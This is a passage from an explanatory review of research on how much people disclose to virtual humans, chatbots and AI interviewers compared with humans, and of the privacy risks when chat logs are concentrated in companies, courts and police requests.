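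A second study removed the difference in wording by printing the virtual human's questions on the anonymous form. The 126 soldiers and veterans who completed both reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the virtual human and 1.05 on the form. This gap was smaller than in the first study, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about eight times in a hundred. Because the second study was larger and better controlled, the smaller gap suggests that wording or luck had inflated the first study's result.

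The gap in the second study came entirely from people who had scored below the median on a separate symptom checklist. They reported 0.17 symptoms on the form and 0.53 to the virtual human, while those above the median reported almost the same number to both. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the virtual human can detect people who play down their symptoms on paper. That may be right, but random differences between the form and the interview would also raise their numbers, because people who report almost nothing on a form can hardly report less in an interview.

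Lucas and colleagues themselves raise two other problems with both studies. Everyone filled in the anonymous form before meeting the virtual human, so thinking about the questions once may have helped them recall more the second time. Also, a form that allows only yes-or-no answers may miss a symptom that comes out when someone describes their week.

In the second study, participants still in the military reported an average of 0.16 symptoms, compared with 1.27 for veterans, and the virtual human did not narrow that gap. Those still serving may have been healthier, but they also had careers to protect, and a friendly interviewer may do little to ease that concern.

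### When rapport helps and when it gets in the way

Researchers can isolate the effect of rapport by changing only how well a machine listens. Lucas and colleagues cite experiments in which a virtual human nodded or murmured agreement either at suitable moments or at random ones. Suitable timing created more rapport, and virtual humans that behaved this way got people to open up. A recorded interviewer cannot listen but may have some of the same effect. *Video in Survey Interviews* reports that people disclosed more on several questions to an interviewer on recorded video than on a web form.

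This seems to conflict with the finding that people disclose less to a face on the screen than to a voice alone. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025), a short review of research on chatbots and voice assistants, notes that studies disagree about whether a stronger sense of someone being there raises or lowers disclosure. Both results could be right if human-like behavior makes people want to keep talking but also reminds them that a listener might judge. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) proposes much the same about interviews led by AI models. Without a human interviewer, people feel less judged but are also less engaged, so they may admit an awkward fact and then say little about it.

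The balance can change as people get used to a machine. Gratch and colleagues cite a dissertation by Vardoulakis in which patients used a health program over time. Those who used a virtual human gave increasingly flattering answers, while those who used a text-based system gave less flattering ones. A single-session interview would not show this change.

A chatbot that remembers people can build more rapport with them, but it also makes them feel less anonymous. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compares a chatbot presented as a stranger at each meeting with one presented as familiar. People described the stranger as anonymous and free of judgment. They were more comfortable telling it about their emotions, but only if it asked about emotions in the first of two sessions. If the first session covered facts instead, the difference in comfort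 disappeared, and people enjoyed the familiar chatbot more. Starting with facts is closer to how people get to know one another, and it may give rapport time to make up for the lost anonymity.

*Tailored to you* (2026) followed people's use of chatbots over repeated sessions. Scores on a self-disclosure questionnaire were no different for a chatbot with memory than for one without, and a count of the personal details in the conversations suggested that people may have shared more with the one that had memory. If being hard to identify were the main reason people confide in machines, they should have shared less with a chatbot that remembered them.

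### When the machine goes first

People tend to confide in someone who has confided in them. If they apply this habit to computers, they should disclose more to a program that first reveals something about itself. Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, tested this with a computer that interviewed people using only text. People were more likely to reveal intimate information after the computer had disclosed something, and the sequence of the exchange also mattered. They also liked the computer more. In a second experiment, Moon found evidence that exchanging intimate information with a computer can affect how consumers behave toward it later.

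Moon's computer had no face or voice, so people don't seem to need a lifelike character to respond to a disclosure with one of their own. *When AI chatbots understand emotions* describes more recent research with a similar result, in which users disclosed more to chatbots that volunteered personal information. Users also trusted these chatbots more, because the disclosures made the chatbots seem more human.

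When someone confides in them, people may write more about themselves in return without being more intimate. *Knowing me, knowing you*, a pilot study, randomly assigned people either to read some personal information about the experimenter before answering six open questions online or to go straight to the questions. Those who read it wrote more about themselves, but raters did not score their answers as significantly more intimate. The disclosure came from a human, so the habit of returning one gives machines no special advantage. *From perception to behavior* proposes that text itself may strengthen this habit, because a disclosure seems more intimate in writing than face to face, and people respond with a more intimate one of their own.

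Returned disclosure therefore explains how a machine can get people to open up, but not why they would tell it more than they would tell a person. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people tell machines more because they are less afraid of being judged. Someone who confides in a computer because it confided in them is treating it as a social partner, and people usually want to look good to social partners. Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that virtual humans may lead people to manage their image more than a plain questionnaire does.

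### The belief that machines are safer

People may also open up to machines because they assume that machines keep secrets better than humans do. Sundar and Kim's *Machine Heuristic* (2019) is named after this rule of thumb, that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, part of the reasoning may be that machines do not gossip and have no unlawful plans for people's data.

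To separate this belief from fear of judgment, Sundar and Kim chose information that is risky but not shameful to share. They asked 160 people recruited online to book a flight through a chat agent that was either a human or a machine. The agent found a flight and asked for a credit card number. Participants said whether they intended to give it, and their responses to five statements about dealing with machines measured how strongly they believed in the rule of thumb.

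People who believed strongly in it were more willing to give their card number to the machine than to the human. For people who did not believe in it, the kind of agent made no difference. The strength of the belief did not affect how willing people were to give the number to a human, so strong believers were not just more trusting in general. Fear of judgment is an unlikely cause, because few people worry that a travel agent will judge them for their card number.

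The result calls for caution because participants only said what they intended to do and did not actually give their card details. Sundar and Kim also measured how strongly participants already held the belief and did not try to change it, so strong believers may have differed from others in other ways, such as how often they shopped online.

People don't always trust a machine more than a person. The Institute for Public Relations' *Consumer Perceived Humanness of Online Organizational Agents* summarizes two studies, of 172 and 375 people, who chatted with agents on company websites. They trusted an agent less when they thought it was a machine. A customer with a complaint may want a person with the authority to fix it, while someone paying for a flight may only want their card number kept safe.

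### When the belief is false

Both the fear of judgment and the trust in machines depend on what people think is happening to their words, and people can be wrong about that. In the experiment with Ellie, a human operator was controlling her for some of the people who believed they were talking to software. They seem to have been as unguarded as those who really were talking to software, since Gratch and colleagues found no sign that the effect of belief depended on who was actually controlling Ellie. Researchers also analyzed the videos afterward, including those of people who thought nobody was observing them.

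Outside the laboratory, people often can't tell whether they are talking to a human or a machine. According to the Institute for Public Relations' summary, more than a third of participants mistook one for the other. Even someone who correctly identifies a machine may be wrong about who sees the conversation later.

People often judge the risks of disclosure by appearances. In four experiments, *Strangers on a Plane* (John, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2011) found that people's willingness to reveal sensitive information depends on cues that have little connection to the actual danger. For example, *Online Privacy Heuristics that Predict Information Disclosure* (Sundar, Kim and colleagues, 2020) mentions that people disclose more on a website with an unprofessional design. There is no reason to think such a site protects data better.

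A chat window gives few signs that anyone else might read the text. Users see no face react and get their replies from a program, but the log stays on a company's servers. Some people do think about storage. *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones* points out that respondents might disclose less by text if they worry that someone will find their answers on a phone, a synced computer or a service provider's database. How much people disclose can therefore depend on whether they expect someone to read it, even when they are wrong.

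Companies therefore have a reason to encourage the belief that no human is involved. Sundar suggested that designers could increase trust by making clear that a system is a machine with no human in the loop. He also warned that operators could exploit users' faith in machines to extract personal information. Telling users that no human is involved would probably encourage disclosure even if it were false, and users can't check the claim from the chat window.

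## Whether the effect holds for present-day chatbots

Most of the experiments so far used fixed questionnaires, recorded voices or animated characters with a limited stock of replies. Present-day chatbots run on large language models, which compose a new reply to whatever the user writes. The user is still alone and sees no face, but the replies read much like messages from a person. In most experiments that compare these chatbots with humans, people disclose about equally to both, or more to the human.

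### Equal disclosure in conversation

In *Digital Confessions* (2024), Croes and colleagues compared what 286 people disclosed to a chatbot or a human, each showing either high or low empathy. Participants rated how intimate their disclosures were, and the ratings did not differ between the chatbot and the human. If the two groups were about equal in size, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.33, the average in Weisband and Kiesler's meta-analysis. It could easily have missed a difference half that size.

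People feared judgment less with the chatbot, which fits the usual explanation of why people disclose more to machines, but they trusted the human more. Neither feeling directly affected how intimate their disclosures were; only perceived anonymity did. People can therefore feel less judged by a machine without telling it more. This is a reason for caution about the experiment with Ellie, where the clearest results concerned fear. The chatbot experiment did not vary anonymity, so people who felt anonymous may have differed from the others in other ways.

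Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018), in *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot*, asked whether confiding helps people as much when they think they are talking to a machine. Participants talked about either their feelings or facts, with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a person. Talking about feelings had equivalent effects whichever partner they thought they had. The result is more about the benefits of disclosure than the amount, but it suggests that people who confide in a chatbot have a reason to come back.

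In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) combined nine studies of self-disclosure in a meta-analysis. They included only studies in which the machine did the same job as the human and did it equally well. The average difference in disclosure was 0.025, measured on nearly the same scale as d, with a margin of error from −0.16 to 0.21. They calculated that the results were about eleven times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one.

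Even the upper end of that range is below the older average of 0.33. The two meta-analyses conflict less than they seem to, because they compared different things. Most of the older effect came from replacing an interviewer with something like a form, which does not react. A conversational machine that matches a human's performance does react, so it removes less of what made people guarded. But the newer meta-analysis provides little evidence about the latest models, because its nine studies date from 2024 or earlier and its criteria allowed robots and machines run by hidden operators as well as chatbots.

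The same meta-analysis found that people were less generous to machines than to humans and felt less guilt about wronging a machine. This fits Maréchal and colleagues' coin-toss experiment, in which people cheated more when no human received their reports. People seem to relax some social standards with a machine without necessarily confiding more in it.

### Hearing more from people than from machines

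The Glasgow experiments described earlier generally found that people said more to a person than to a small robot. People disclosed no more to the voice assistant than to the robot. In the largest experiment, people spoke an average of 85 words per answer to the assistant and 127 to the person. They rated their disclosure at 2.98 out of 7 with the assistant and 3.63 with the person.

Laban and colleagues took steps that should have made the machines feel more private. They told participants that nobody would actively listen to what they told the robot or the voice assistant unless something went wrong. They also said that the assistant, a Google device, ran the laboratory's own software, had no connection to Google and was not using Wi-Fi. Fear of eavesdroppers or distrust of a technology company is therefore an unlikely reason for the shorter answers.

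Novelty may be a better explanation. Between 72 and 89 percent of the participants in each experiment had never interacted with a robot. The machines were also poor listeners by present standards, because they delivered scripted lines when an experimenter pressed a button. The human followed the same script and stayed silent while participants answered, but he could nod and look at them naturally. Participants rated him as far more capable of feeling than either machine, which may have given them more reason to keep talking.

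In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025) removed the differences in body and voice by having 22 adults chat with two identical chatbots that followed the same script (Dolan, 2025, *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*). They introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. The questions covered physical health, work, social life and personal goals. People wrote more to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting.

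Most participants nevertheless suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. The researchers propose that people respond to a human name and introduction even without believing them. But each participant met both versions, so the contrast was easy to notice, and some may have behaved as they thought the researchers expected. Participants gave Sam longer answers, but they used more emotional language with D12 and rated it slightly friendlier.

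### The effect of an AI label

A larger experiment gave different people different labels, which made its purpose harder to guess. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), recruited German university students for a 15-minute exchange designed to make strangers feel close, and 334 of them were part of the comparison of labels. Each answered eight personal questions, about things like their most treasured memory, and read a partner's answer after each one.

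The researchers simulated the partners using answers prepared in advance. Some answers came from real students and others from PaLM 2, an older Google language model writing as six fictional students. The researchers told some participants that their partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of where the answers came from.

| Average result | Partner labelled human | Partner labelled AI |
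|---|---|---|
| Closeness, from 1 to 9 | 4.17 | 3.72 |
| Words written by the participant | 198 | 182 |
| Self-disclosure score | 34.05 | 34.14 |

People who thought their partner was an AI felt less close to it and wrote about 8 percent less (d of about 0.25 for both). The self-disclosure score, which measures the share of words that refer to the writer, emotions or social life, barely changed, so what they wrote was about as personal.

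However, the score is based on certain words, so it is a crude measure of how much people reveal. "I love my friends and family" would score very high despite revealing almost nothing, and "the test found chlamydia" contains hardly any of the words that count, though it reveals a lot. The experiment shows that an AI label made people write less, but not whether they withheld a particular secret.

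The content of the partner's answers also mattered. Among participants who thought their partner was human, those who read PaLM 2's answers felt closer to the partner than those who read real students' answers did (4.48 against 3.85). The model's answers contained more self-disclosure than the students' did, and participants disclosed slightly more in return, although this difference was barely distinguishable from chance. This resembles Moon's finding that people reciprocate a computer's disclosures. A chatbot's answers could therefore lead people to disclose more, even though knowing that it is a machine makes them write less.

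An ordinary assistant does not usually claim to have a childhood or a best friend, so this effect may be weaker outside the laboratory. An assistant can still respond with sympathy, however. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites research in which people disclosed more to empathetic language-model agents than to ones that kept to facts.

### Imagined medical conversations

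The least favorable result for chatbots comes from the imagined mental health consultation described earlier, in which participants did not talk to a chatbot. Alsaad and colleagues found that people were most willing to disclose to a doctor in person and least willing to disclose to a chatbot.

According to the article, people were less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans, but only the gap between the chatbot and the in-person doctor was clear. The margin of error for the gap between the chatbot and the texting doctor runs from 0.09 in the chatbot's favor to 0.83 in the doctor's. The real difference could be anything from negligible to considerable, especially since many people in the texting group thought the doctor was a machine.

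Participants also rated how free they would feel to discuss their mental health. The averages were 4.76 for the doctor in person, 4.52 for the doctor by text and 4.44 for the chatbot, too close together to show a difference. The chatbot therefore did not increase even the feeling of freedom that is supposed to lead to disclosure. In *Digital Confessions* and the experiment with Ellie, people did feel less judged by a machine, but they had just had a conversation, whereas Alsaad's participants had only read one. People may need to say something embarrassing and see that nothing happens before they feel less judged.

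Alsaad and colleagues suggest that people may doubt a chatbot's accountability, worry about what happens to their data, or miss real understanding. These reasons are plausible, but the study did not measure privacy concerns or perceived risk, so it cannot show that they caused the gap.

In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) posed similar scenarios to a representative sample of 1,388 Dutch adults in September 2025. Participants imagined having a condition such as anemia or an eating disorder, seeing a doctor or psychologist about it, and then asking an AI chatbot a question or having it summarize a letter. Their average willingness to share personal information, such as medical data, was 2.61 out of 5, somewhat below the midpoint.

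People were about as willing to share information about highly sensitive conditions as about less sensitive ones. They were slightly less inclined to use the chatbot for the highly sensitive ones (2.75 compared with 2.83). In the older questionnaire studies, by contrast, the computer's advantage grew as the questions became more sensitive.

The Dutch result does not contradict that pattern, because Beets and colleagues did not ask how willing people would be to tell a human. Suppose willingness to tell a human falls from 4 to 2 as the subject becomes more embarrassing, while willingness to tell a chatbot stays at 2.6. People would then be more willing to tell a human about the least embarrassing subjects and a chatbot about the most embarrassing ones, without having become more open with the chatbot. The scenarios also began after a visit to a professional, so they provide little evidence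 about problems that people have never mentioned to anyone.

### AI interviewers and sensitive questions

Researchers have also begun to use language models as interviewers. These trials are closer to ordinary chatbot use because the system can respond to what people say. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI interviewers that speak aloud, suggests using them for subjects such as money and sexuality, where people may give a human interviewer answers that make them look good.

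According to Fast Company Middle East, Xavier Jaravel and colleagues had a chatbot interview people about subjects including French politics and what gives life meaning. Afterward, half said they would rather do another interview with an AI, about 15 percent preferred a human, and about 35 percent did not mind. Jaravel said that those who preferred the AI felt they could share their thoughts without being judged. This preference does not show that people admitted more to the AI, and the same was true of the early computer interviews of patients.

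Averages from people who finish an interview can also leave out those who dislike the interviewer most. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025), an AI system called 104 members of an American survey panel, and 70 answered. The system told them it was an AI and gave them the chance to stop, and 29 hung up during this introduction. Thirty of the other 41 finished the survey. In a follow-up call, most of those reached said they were at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human one.

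The follow-up included only people who had answered at least one of the AI's questions, so it left out the 29 who had hung up. But a human conducted it, and some people may have been too polite to say they preferred the machine. People also hang up on human interviewers, but the trial had no comparable group of human calls. It measured comfort and completion, not what people were willing to admit.

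A system can also miss things because it does not ask about them. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, 15 students felt less social pressure from an AI interviewer but elaborated less. The interviewer mainly asked for an example or more detail in only 21 of its 428 turns. The students' typical answer was about 18 words long, almost the same as in a later conversation with a researcher. That conversation was about a different subject, so the comparison is loose, but the students do not seem to have talked less simply because they were talking to a machine. Some of the shallowness probably came from weak follow-up questions, which a newer model or better instructions could improve.

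People who hold something back may not say so in the conversation. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) examined the transcripts of AI interviews that participants had rated least comfortable. People who disclosed little were especially uneasy about discussing sensitive matters, such as discrimination, in detail. They often reported this only in a survey afterward, not to the AI interviewer. A company that has only the conversation log would not see that unease.

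### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments that compared a machine with a real, supposed or imagined human differ in several ways at once.

| Study | People | What they did | Human in the comparison | Who received more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Digital Confessions* | 286 | Disclosed, then rated intimacy | Human partner | No clear difference |
| Laban and colleagues, largest experiment | 61 | Answered aloud | Person in the room | The person |
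| Warren-Smith and colleagues | 22 | Typed answers | Chatbot introduced as human | The supposed human |
| Kleinert and colleagues, label comparison | 334 | Typed answers | Same partners, labelled human | Longer but equally personal answers to the supposed human |
| Alsaad and colleagues | 373 | Imagined answering | Doctor in person or by text | Doctor in person; no clear difference by text |

People may rate machines lower when they imagine a conversation than when they have one. In Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis, studies where people only imagined the interaction found that they rated machines far below humans on qualities such as rapport and empathy, with an average difference of −0.71. Studies where people actually interacted found no clear difference (0.08). The meta-analysis did not make this comparison for disclosure. If the same is true of disclosure, Alsaad's result underestimates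 what people would tell a real chatbot. This effect would not explain the results from Glasgow or the experiment with Sam, because those participants gave real answers.

Experience with machines could explain more. Laban told Dolan that in his earlier work, people meeting a machine for the first time had disclosed more to humans. In the Dutch survey, people who had never used an AI chatbot were less willing to share information with one than those who had, and people who used chatbots more often for health questions were more willing. Using chatbots may have made people more comfortable with sharing, or people who were already comfortable may have used them more. Either way, experiments with first-time users are a poor guide to what regular users disclose.

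Almost all of these comparisons also lasted a single session. The longer studies described earlier compared machines only with other machines, so they cannot show whether regular users come to tell a chatbot more than they would tell a human.

How the stakes affect disclosure may depend on what the machine is for. Weisband and Kiesler found the largest effects among patients, who had more to lose by admitting something, while Alsaad's participants preferred the doctor to the chatbot. In many of the early clinical studies, patients used the computer to tell a doctor something, whereas Alsaad's chatbot took the doctor's place. Someone who hears voices may want to tell a person who can examine and treat them, but might happily type the symptom into a clinic's computer beforehand.

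Stakes can also make people wary of the organization that uses the machine. The students in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* based their trust on how much seemed to depend on the interview and on what using an AI implied about the organizer. Several brought up job interviews, although the researchers had not mentioned hiring. They were anticipating what such an interview would be like, so their remarks do not show how applicants behave.

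People may also hold back because they distrust the company behind a chatbot, but none of the experiments in the table varied which company ran the chatbot or what it did with the answers. In the Dutch survey, people who saw greater risks, such as leaks of private information, were less willing to disclose, but this link was about a third as strong as the link between willingness and expected benefits. People who expect useful help may accept a privacy risk they recognize.

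Together, the experiments give little support to the claim that people tell a present-day chatbot more in a given conversation than they would tell a human. The difference appears to be small when the human also chats by text, and people may even write less when their chat partner is labeled as AI. None of the experiments tests whether regular users share more real secrets with a current chatbot than with a person face to face, which is the comparison that matters most for users.

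### Disclosure per encounter and total disclosure

In an experiment, the researcher decides whom people talk to, when, and usually about what, so the experiment measures disclosure per encounter, or how much a person reveals in one conversation. Outside the laboratory, people choose whether to have the conversation at all. Total disclosure is everything they reveal to a listener across all their conversations with that listener, including the ones they would not have had with anyone else.

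Suppose 100 people are worried about their drinking. Twenty raise it with a doctor, and each reveals five relevant facts. Sixty raise it with a chatbot, and each reveals four. The doctors learn more per conversation, but they hear 100 facts in total, while the chatbot's logs contain 240. An experiment that sent half of the people to a doctor and half to a chatbot would not detect this, because it would require everyone to discuss their drinking, and most of them would not have raised it with a doctor.

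Frequent use can widen the gap in disclosure. A patient may see a doctor for fifteen minutes twice a year but can use a chatbot at any hour of any day. If someone chats once a week and reveals one new fact each time, that adds up to 52 facts in a year. Real users would repeat themselves, so new facts would accumulate more slowly than chats.

Some evidence suggests that people choose chatbots for things they avoid telling others. In the American survey, 39 percent of AI users had done so. Even in a brief, guarded account, the respondent with the childhood story told the machine more than they had told anyone else. Jaravel's participants also preferred an AI interviewer to a human one by more than three to one.

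According to United Nations University, people send ChatGPT more than 47 million messages a day about relationships and personal reflection. No interviewer or clinic collects anything on that scale, though not every message contains a secret, and one person may send dozens in an evening.

Some people also choose not to talk to chatbots, which reduces how much they disclose to them overall. The 29 people who hung up on the AI telephone interviewer told it nothing, though they might have talked freely if they had stayed. In the Dutch survey, 57 percent of participants said they had used an AI chatbot, but the average frequency of using one for health questions was 1.53 on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Many people therefore still tell chatbots little or nothing.

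Most of what people disclose to chatbots probably comes from those who find them easy to talk to. A randomized experiment averages these people with others who would never confide in a machine. This is the right way to measure the effect of the listener, but it probably understates what regular users tell a chatbot in their own time. Measuring total disclosure would require following the same people for months and recording what they told both machines and humans, which none of these studies did.

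A person may tell a doctor about their drinking, a friend about their marriage and a sister about their debts, so each knows only one part. If the person discusses all three with a chatbot, the same account's history may include them all. That history can then contain more than any one of those people knows, even if no single conversation is unusually revealing.

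## What people confide to chatbots and where the risks gather

Surveys and experiments can only suggest what people's chat histories contain. Companies hold the logs, so outside researchers sometimes ask users to donate their own. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters such as friends, romantic partners and therapists. Of these users, 237 donated 4,664 chat sessions containing 464,687 messages.

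A language model sorted the messages by how much they revealed, counting those with personal, sensitive or emotionally vulnerable material as high disclosure. Its labels matched those of human annotators about 92 percent of the time. Among high-disclosure conversations, 60.8 percent involved emotional distress, 18.0 percent suicidal thoughts and 17.5 percent substance use. Some users described a constant fear of death that they could not explain. Another user recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". Low-disclosure conversations were more abstract, and 26.2 percent of them dealt with philosophical views.

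The 18.0 percent figure for mentions of suicide is a share of the most revealing conversations, not of all chats. Some of the material may also be fiction. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68.0 percent of the donated sessions and dark or taboo role-play in 30.7 percent, and software may mistake a character's despair for the user's. Donors chose which chats to share and probably withheld some of the most embarrassing. The distinction between fiction and confession matters less for privacy, because a stranger who reads a dark fantasy may take it for a confession.

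Only 11.8 percent of those surveyed said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 92.9 percent of the donors had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship.

General-purpose assistants receive a smaller share of such material. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and used software to look for requests for personal guidance. CalcSnippets' *Six Percent of Claude Conversations Seeking Life Advice* reports that about 6 percent sought such guidance, and that 76 percent of those concerned health, careers, relationships or money. In another analysis, Anthropic found that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 percent of conversations.

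### Disclosure and well-being

In the Character.AI survey, the people who confided most in chatbots tended to have fewer relatives and friends they could discuss private matters with. Those who used chatbots mainly for companionship also reported lower well-being than other users, and the gap grew with disclosure. It was 0.28 at an average level of disclosure, in the units of Zhang and colleagues' model. It widened by 0.38 with each standard deviation of extra disclosure (margin of error 0.14 to 0.63), reaching about 0.66 at one standard deviation above average. Among people who used chatbots mainly for other purposes, those who disclosed more reported slightly higher well-being.

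This does not show that confiding in a chatbot makes people unhappy. The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so the unhappiness may have come first. People who feel low and have nobody to call may confide in a chatbot more. A divorce or an illness could cause both the low mood and the long talks with a chatbot. The result also depends on how companionship users are defined. Only about 133 people named companionship as their main purpose. When the researchers instead classified people by how they described their relationship with their chatbot, the extra gap shrank to 0.11, which could be due to chance.

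A randomized experiment comes closer to showing cause. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes a working paper from CESifo, a Munich research network. The researchers assigned half of 12,365 French adults to hold personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days, and the other half lived as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations, but by the end of the month they reported more loneliness and less life satisfaction than the control group, and they spent less time with friends and family.

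Random assignment rules out the possibility that lonelier people had chosen to chat more. However, the experiment varied whether people had these conversations, not how much they revealed in them, so the harm could come from spending evenings typing instead of going out, regardless of what they disclosed. Participants also talked to a chatbot because researchers had asked them to, and people who seek one out to confide in may react differently.

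### A small share of a very large number

The newest company figures on users in distress are from October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of weekly users whose chats show each of three kinds of warning sign. The last column multiplies these shares by the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported four months later in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

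| Sign in the user's chats | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,350,000 |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,350,000 |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. OpenAI also warns that such conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can shift the numbers considerably, and that it has to accept some false alarms for its software to catch enough real cases. The figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

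These figures also describe a single week. Over a year, the share of users who show suicidal planning could be anywhere from 0.15 percent, if the same people do so every week, to nearly 8 percent, if different people do so each week. We can't determine the yearly share from the weekly figure alone. In any given week, though, only a small minority of users make the most dangerous disclosures.

Confidences that people once spread among therapists, friends and diaries are now also concentrated in a handful of companies, so a single decision can affect all of them. In May 2025, in a copyright lawsuit brought by news publishers, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order ended that September, but OpenAI still had to produce a sample of 20 million chats written by people who had no part in the dispute, after removing details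 such as names and phone numbers.

### Long and emotional conversations

People reveal more to a chatbot over repeated conversations. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They made about three personal disclosures per session. The count rose by about 0.16 per session if the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, and by about 0.25 if it did. By the fifth day, that adds up to about 0.6 more disclosures per session without memory, and 1.0 more with it, than on the first day.

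After a week of asking a chatbot for advice, participants were more comfortable asking it than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. But they had practiced only with the chatbot, and no comparison group spent the week asking humans.

*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, October 2026) tested how a chatbot's replies depend on what the user disclosed earlier. A language model played users who revealed prescribed amounts, ranging from small talk to emotional vulnerability. The researchers brought conversations with different histories to the same point, sent the same message in each, and compared the replies of four models. Because no real users took part, the study does not measure how much people disclose as a conversation goes on.

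The simulated user's earlier disclosures clearly changed the model's response in 119 of 832 comparisons, or about 14 percent. Most often, they affected whether the model accepted the user's account of a situation or challenged it. In one case, the user spoke of concentrating on work and climbing. The model praised this as a smart way to manage energy after one history, but called it a "shield" after a more emotional one. Changing only the order of the disclosures or the depth of the deepest one had little effect. The differences were clearest when the user had confided both more deeply and for longer.

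The effects also persisted after the conversation changed subject. Kwok and colleagues had simulated users move from everyday facts to emotional distress and back. At the end of the emotional stretch, 38 measures of the models' behavior differed clearly from those in a conversation that had stayed shallow. Four everyday messages later, 30 still did, though the typical effect had shrunk to 58 percent of its original size. One simulated user mentioned panic attacks and then moved on to schedules. When the user later needed to find the instructions for a project, the model warned that searching might start another attack. Someone who saw only that last exchange would learn about the panic attacks from the model's reply. Sensitive information can therefore appear in a log well after the message that disclosed it.

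Safeguards can also weaken in long conversations. OpenAI has described this problem and said it was working to fix it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50 percent improvement in safe responses to test conversations in which a risk of suicide or self-harm emerged gradually. It does not give the earlier rate of safe responses, so readers cannot tell how often the model still responds badly.

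### Expected harm from a store of secrets

A simple expression shows how these concentrations combine:

expected harm = number of sensitive records × chance of exposure × harm per exposure.

The table compares one therapist's notes with a chatbot provider's logs, and all its numbers are invented. "Chance" means the probability that, within a year, a given record reaches someone the writer did not want to see it. Harm per exposure can be in any unit, as long as the unit stays the same.

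| | One therapist's notes | Chatbot provider's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive records, one per person | 200 | 10,000,000 |
| Yearly chance of exposure | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harm per exposure | 10 units | 20 units |
| Expected harm per year | 20 units | 200,000 units |

The example assumes that the provider has better security than the therapist, but that each chat log, if exposed, does twice as much harm as a therapist's record because it may cover a person's drinking, marriage and debts together. A chatbot user's expected harm is 0.02 units a year, one-fifth of a patient's 0.1. But the provider's total expected harm is 10,000 times the therapist's because it holds so many more records.

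But the provider should be compared with 50,000 such therapists, the number ten million patients would need. Their combined expected harm would be a million units, five times the provider's. Putting secrets in one place therefore does not necessarily raise the expected harm, but it does make a catastrophe possible. A hacker who copies the provider's whole database gets ten million records, compared with 200 for a burglar who empties one therapist's filing cabinet.

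The expression does not capture this difference. If each of ten million users has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure each year, that could mean that 10,000 users are exposed every year, or that all ten million are exposed once in a thousand years. The expected harm is the same, but a society might find the second much harder to repair. The terms can also affect one another, because a bigger store of records is worth more to thieves, lawyers and investigators, so the chance of exposure may rise with the number of records.

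### Courts and police

The best-documented exposures of chatbot conversations are in court files. The Washington Post found 12 court cases from the previous two years that cited chatbot logs (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*). The true number is probably higher, because police and litigants do not have to present everything they collect.

One log belonged to a 15-year-old, known in the filings as R.K.C., who had sued four social media companies over addiction and mental health problems. Defense lawyers put his intimate conversations with ChatGPT into the public record, including one in which he asked the chatbot to explain something his father had said about money from a settlement. His lawyer said the logs had no bearing on how the case ended.

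The log often comes from the user's own phone. In September 2025, police in Springfield, Missouri, questioned a student, Ryan Schaefer, about 17 damaged cars, and he let them search his phone. They found that on the night of the damage he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him. He later pleaded guilty. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Post that most people consent to such searches, although they can generally insist on a warrant.

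Governments also request user data directly from the companies. OpenAI separately counts requests for chat content, requests for other account data, and emergency requests. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024 and late 2025 with newer figures from its *Trust & transparency*.

| Period | Requests for other data | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
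|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Requests for content rose more than elevenfold in 18 months, but from a very low base. OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts in response to such requests in the second half of 2025, roughly one account for every 11 million of its 900 million weekly users. An ordinary user is very unlikely to be exposed this way, though the chance is much higher for someone the police already suspect.

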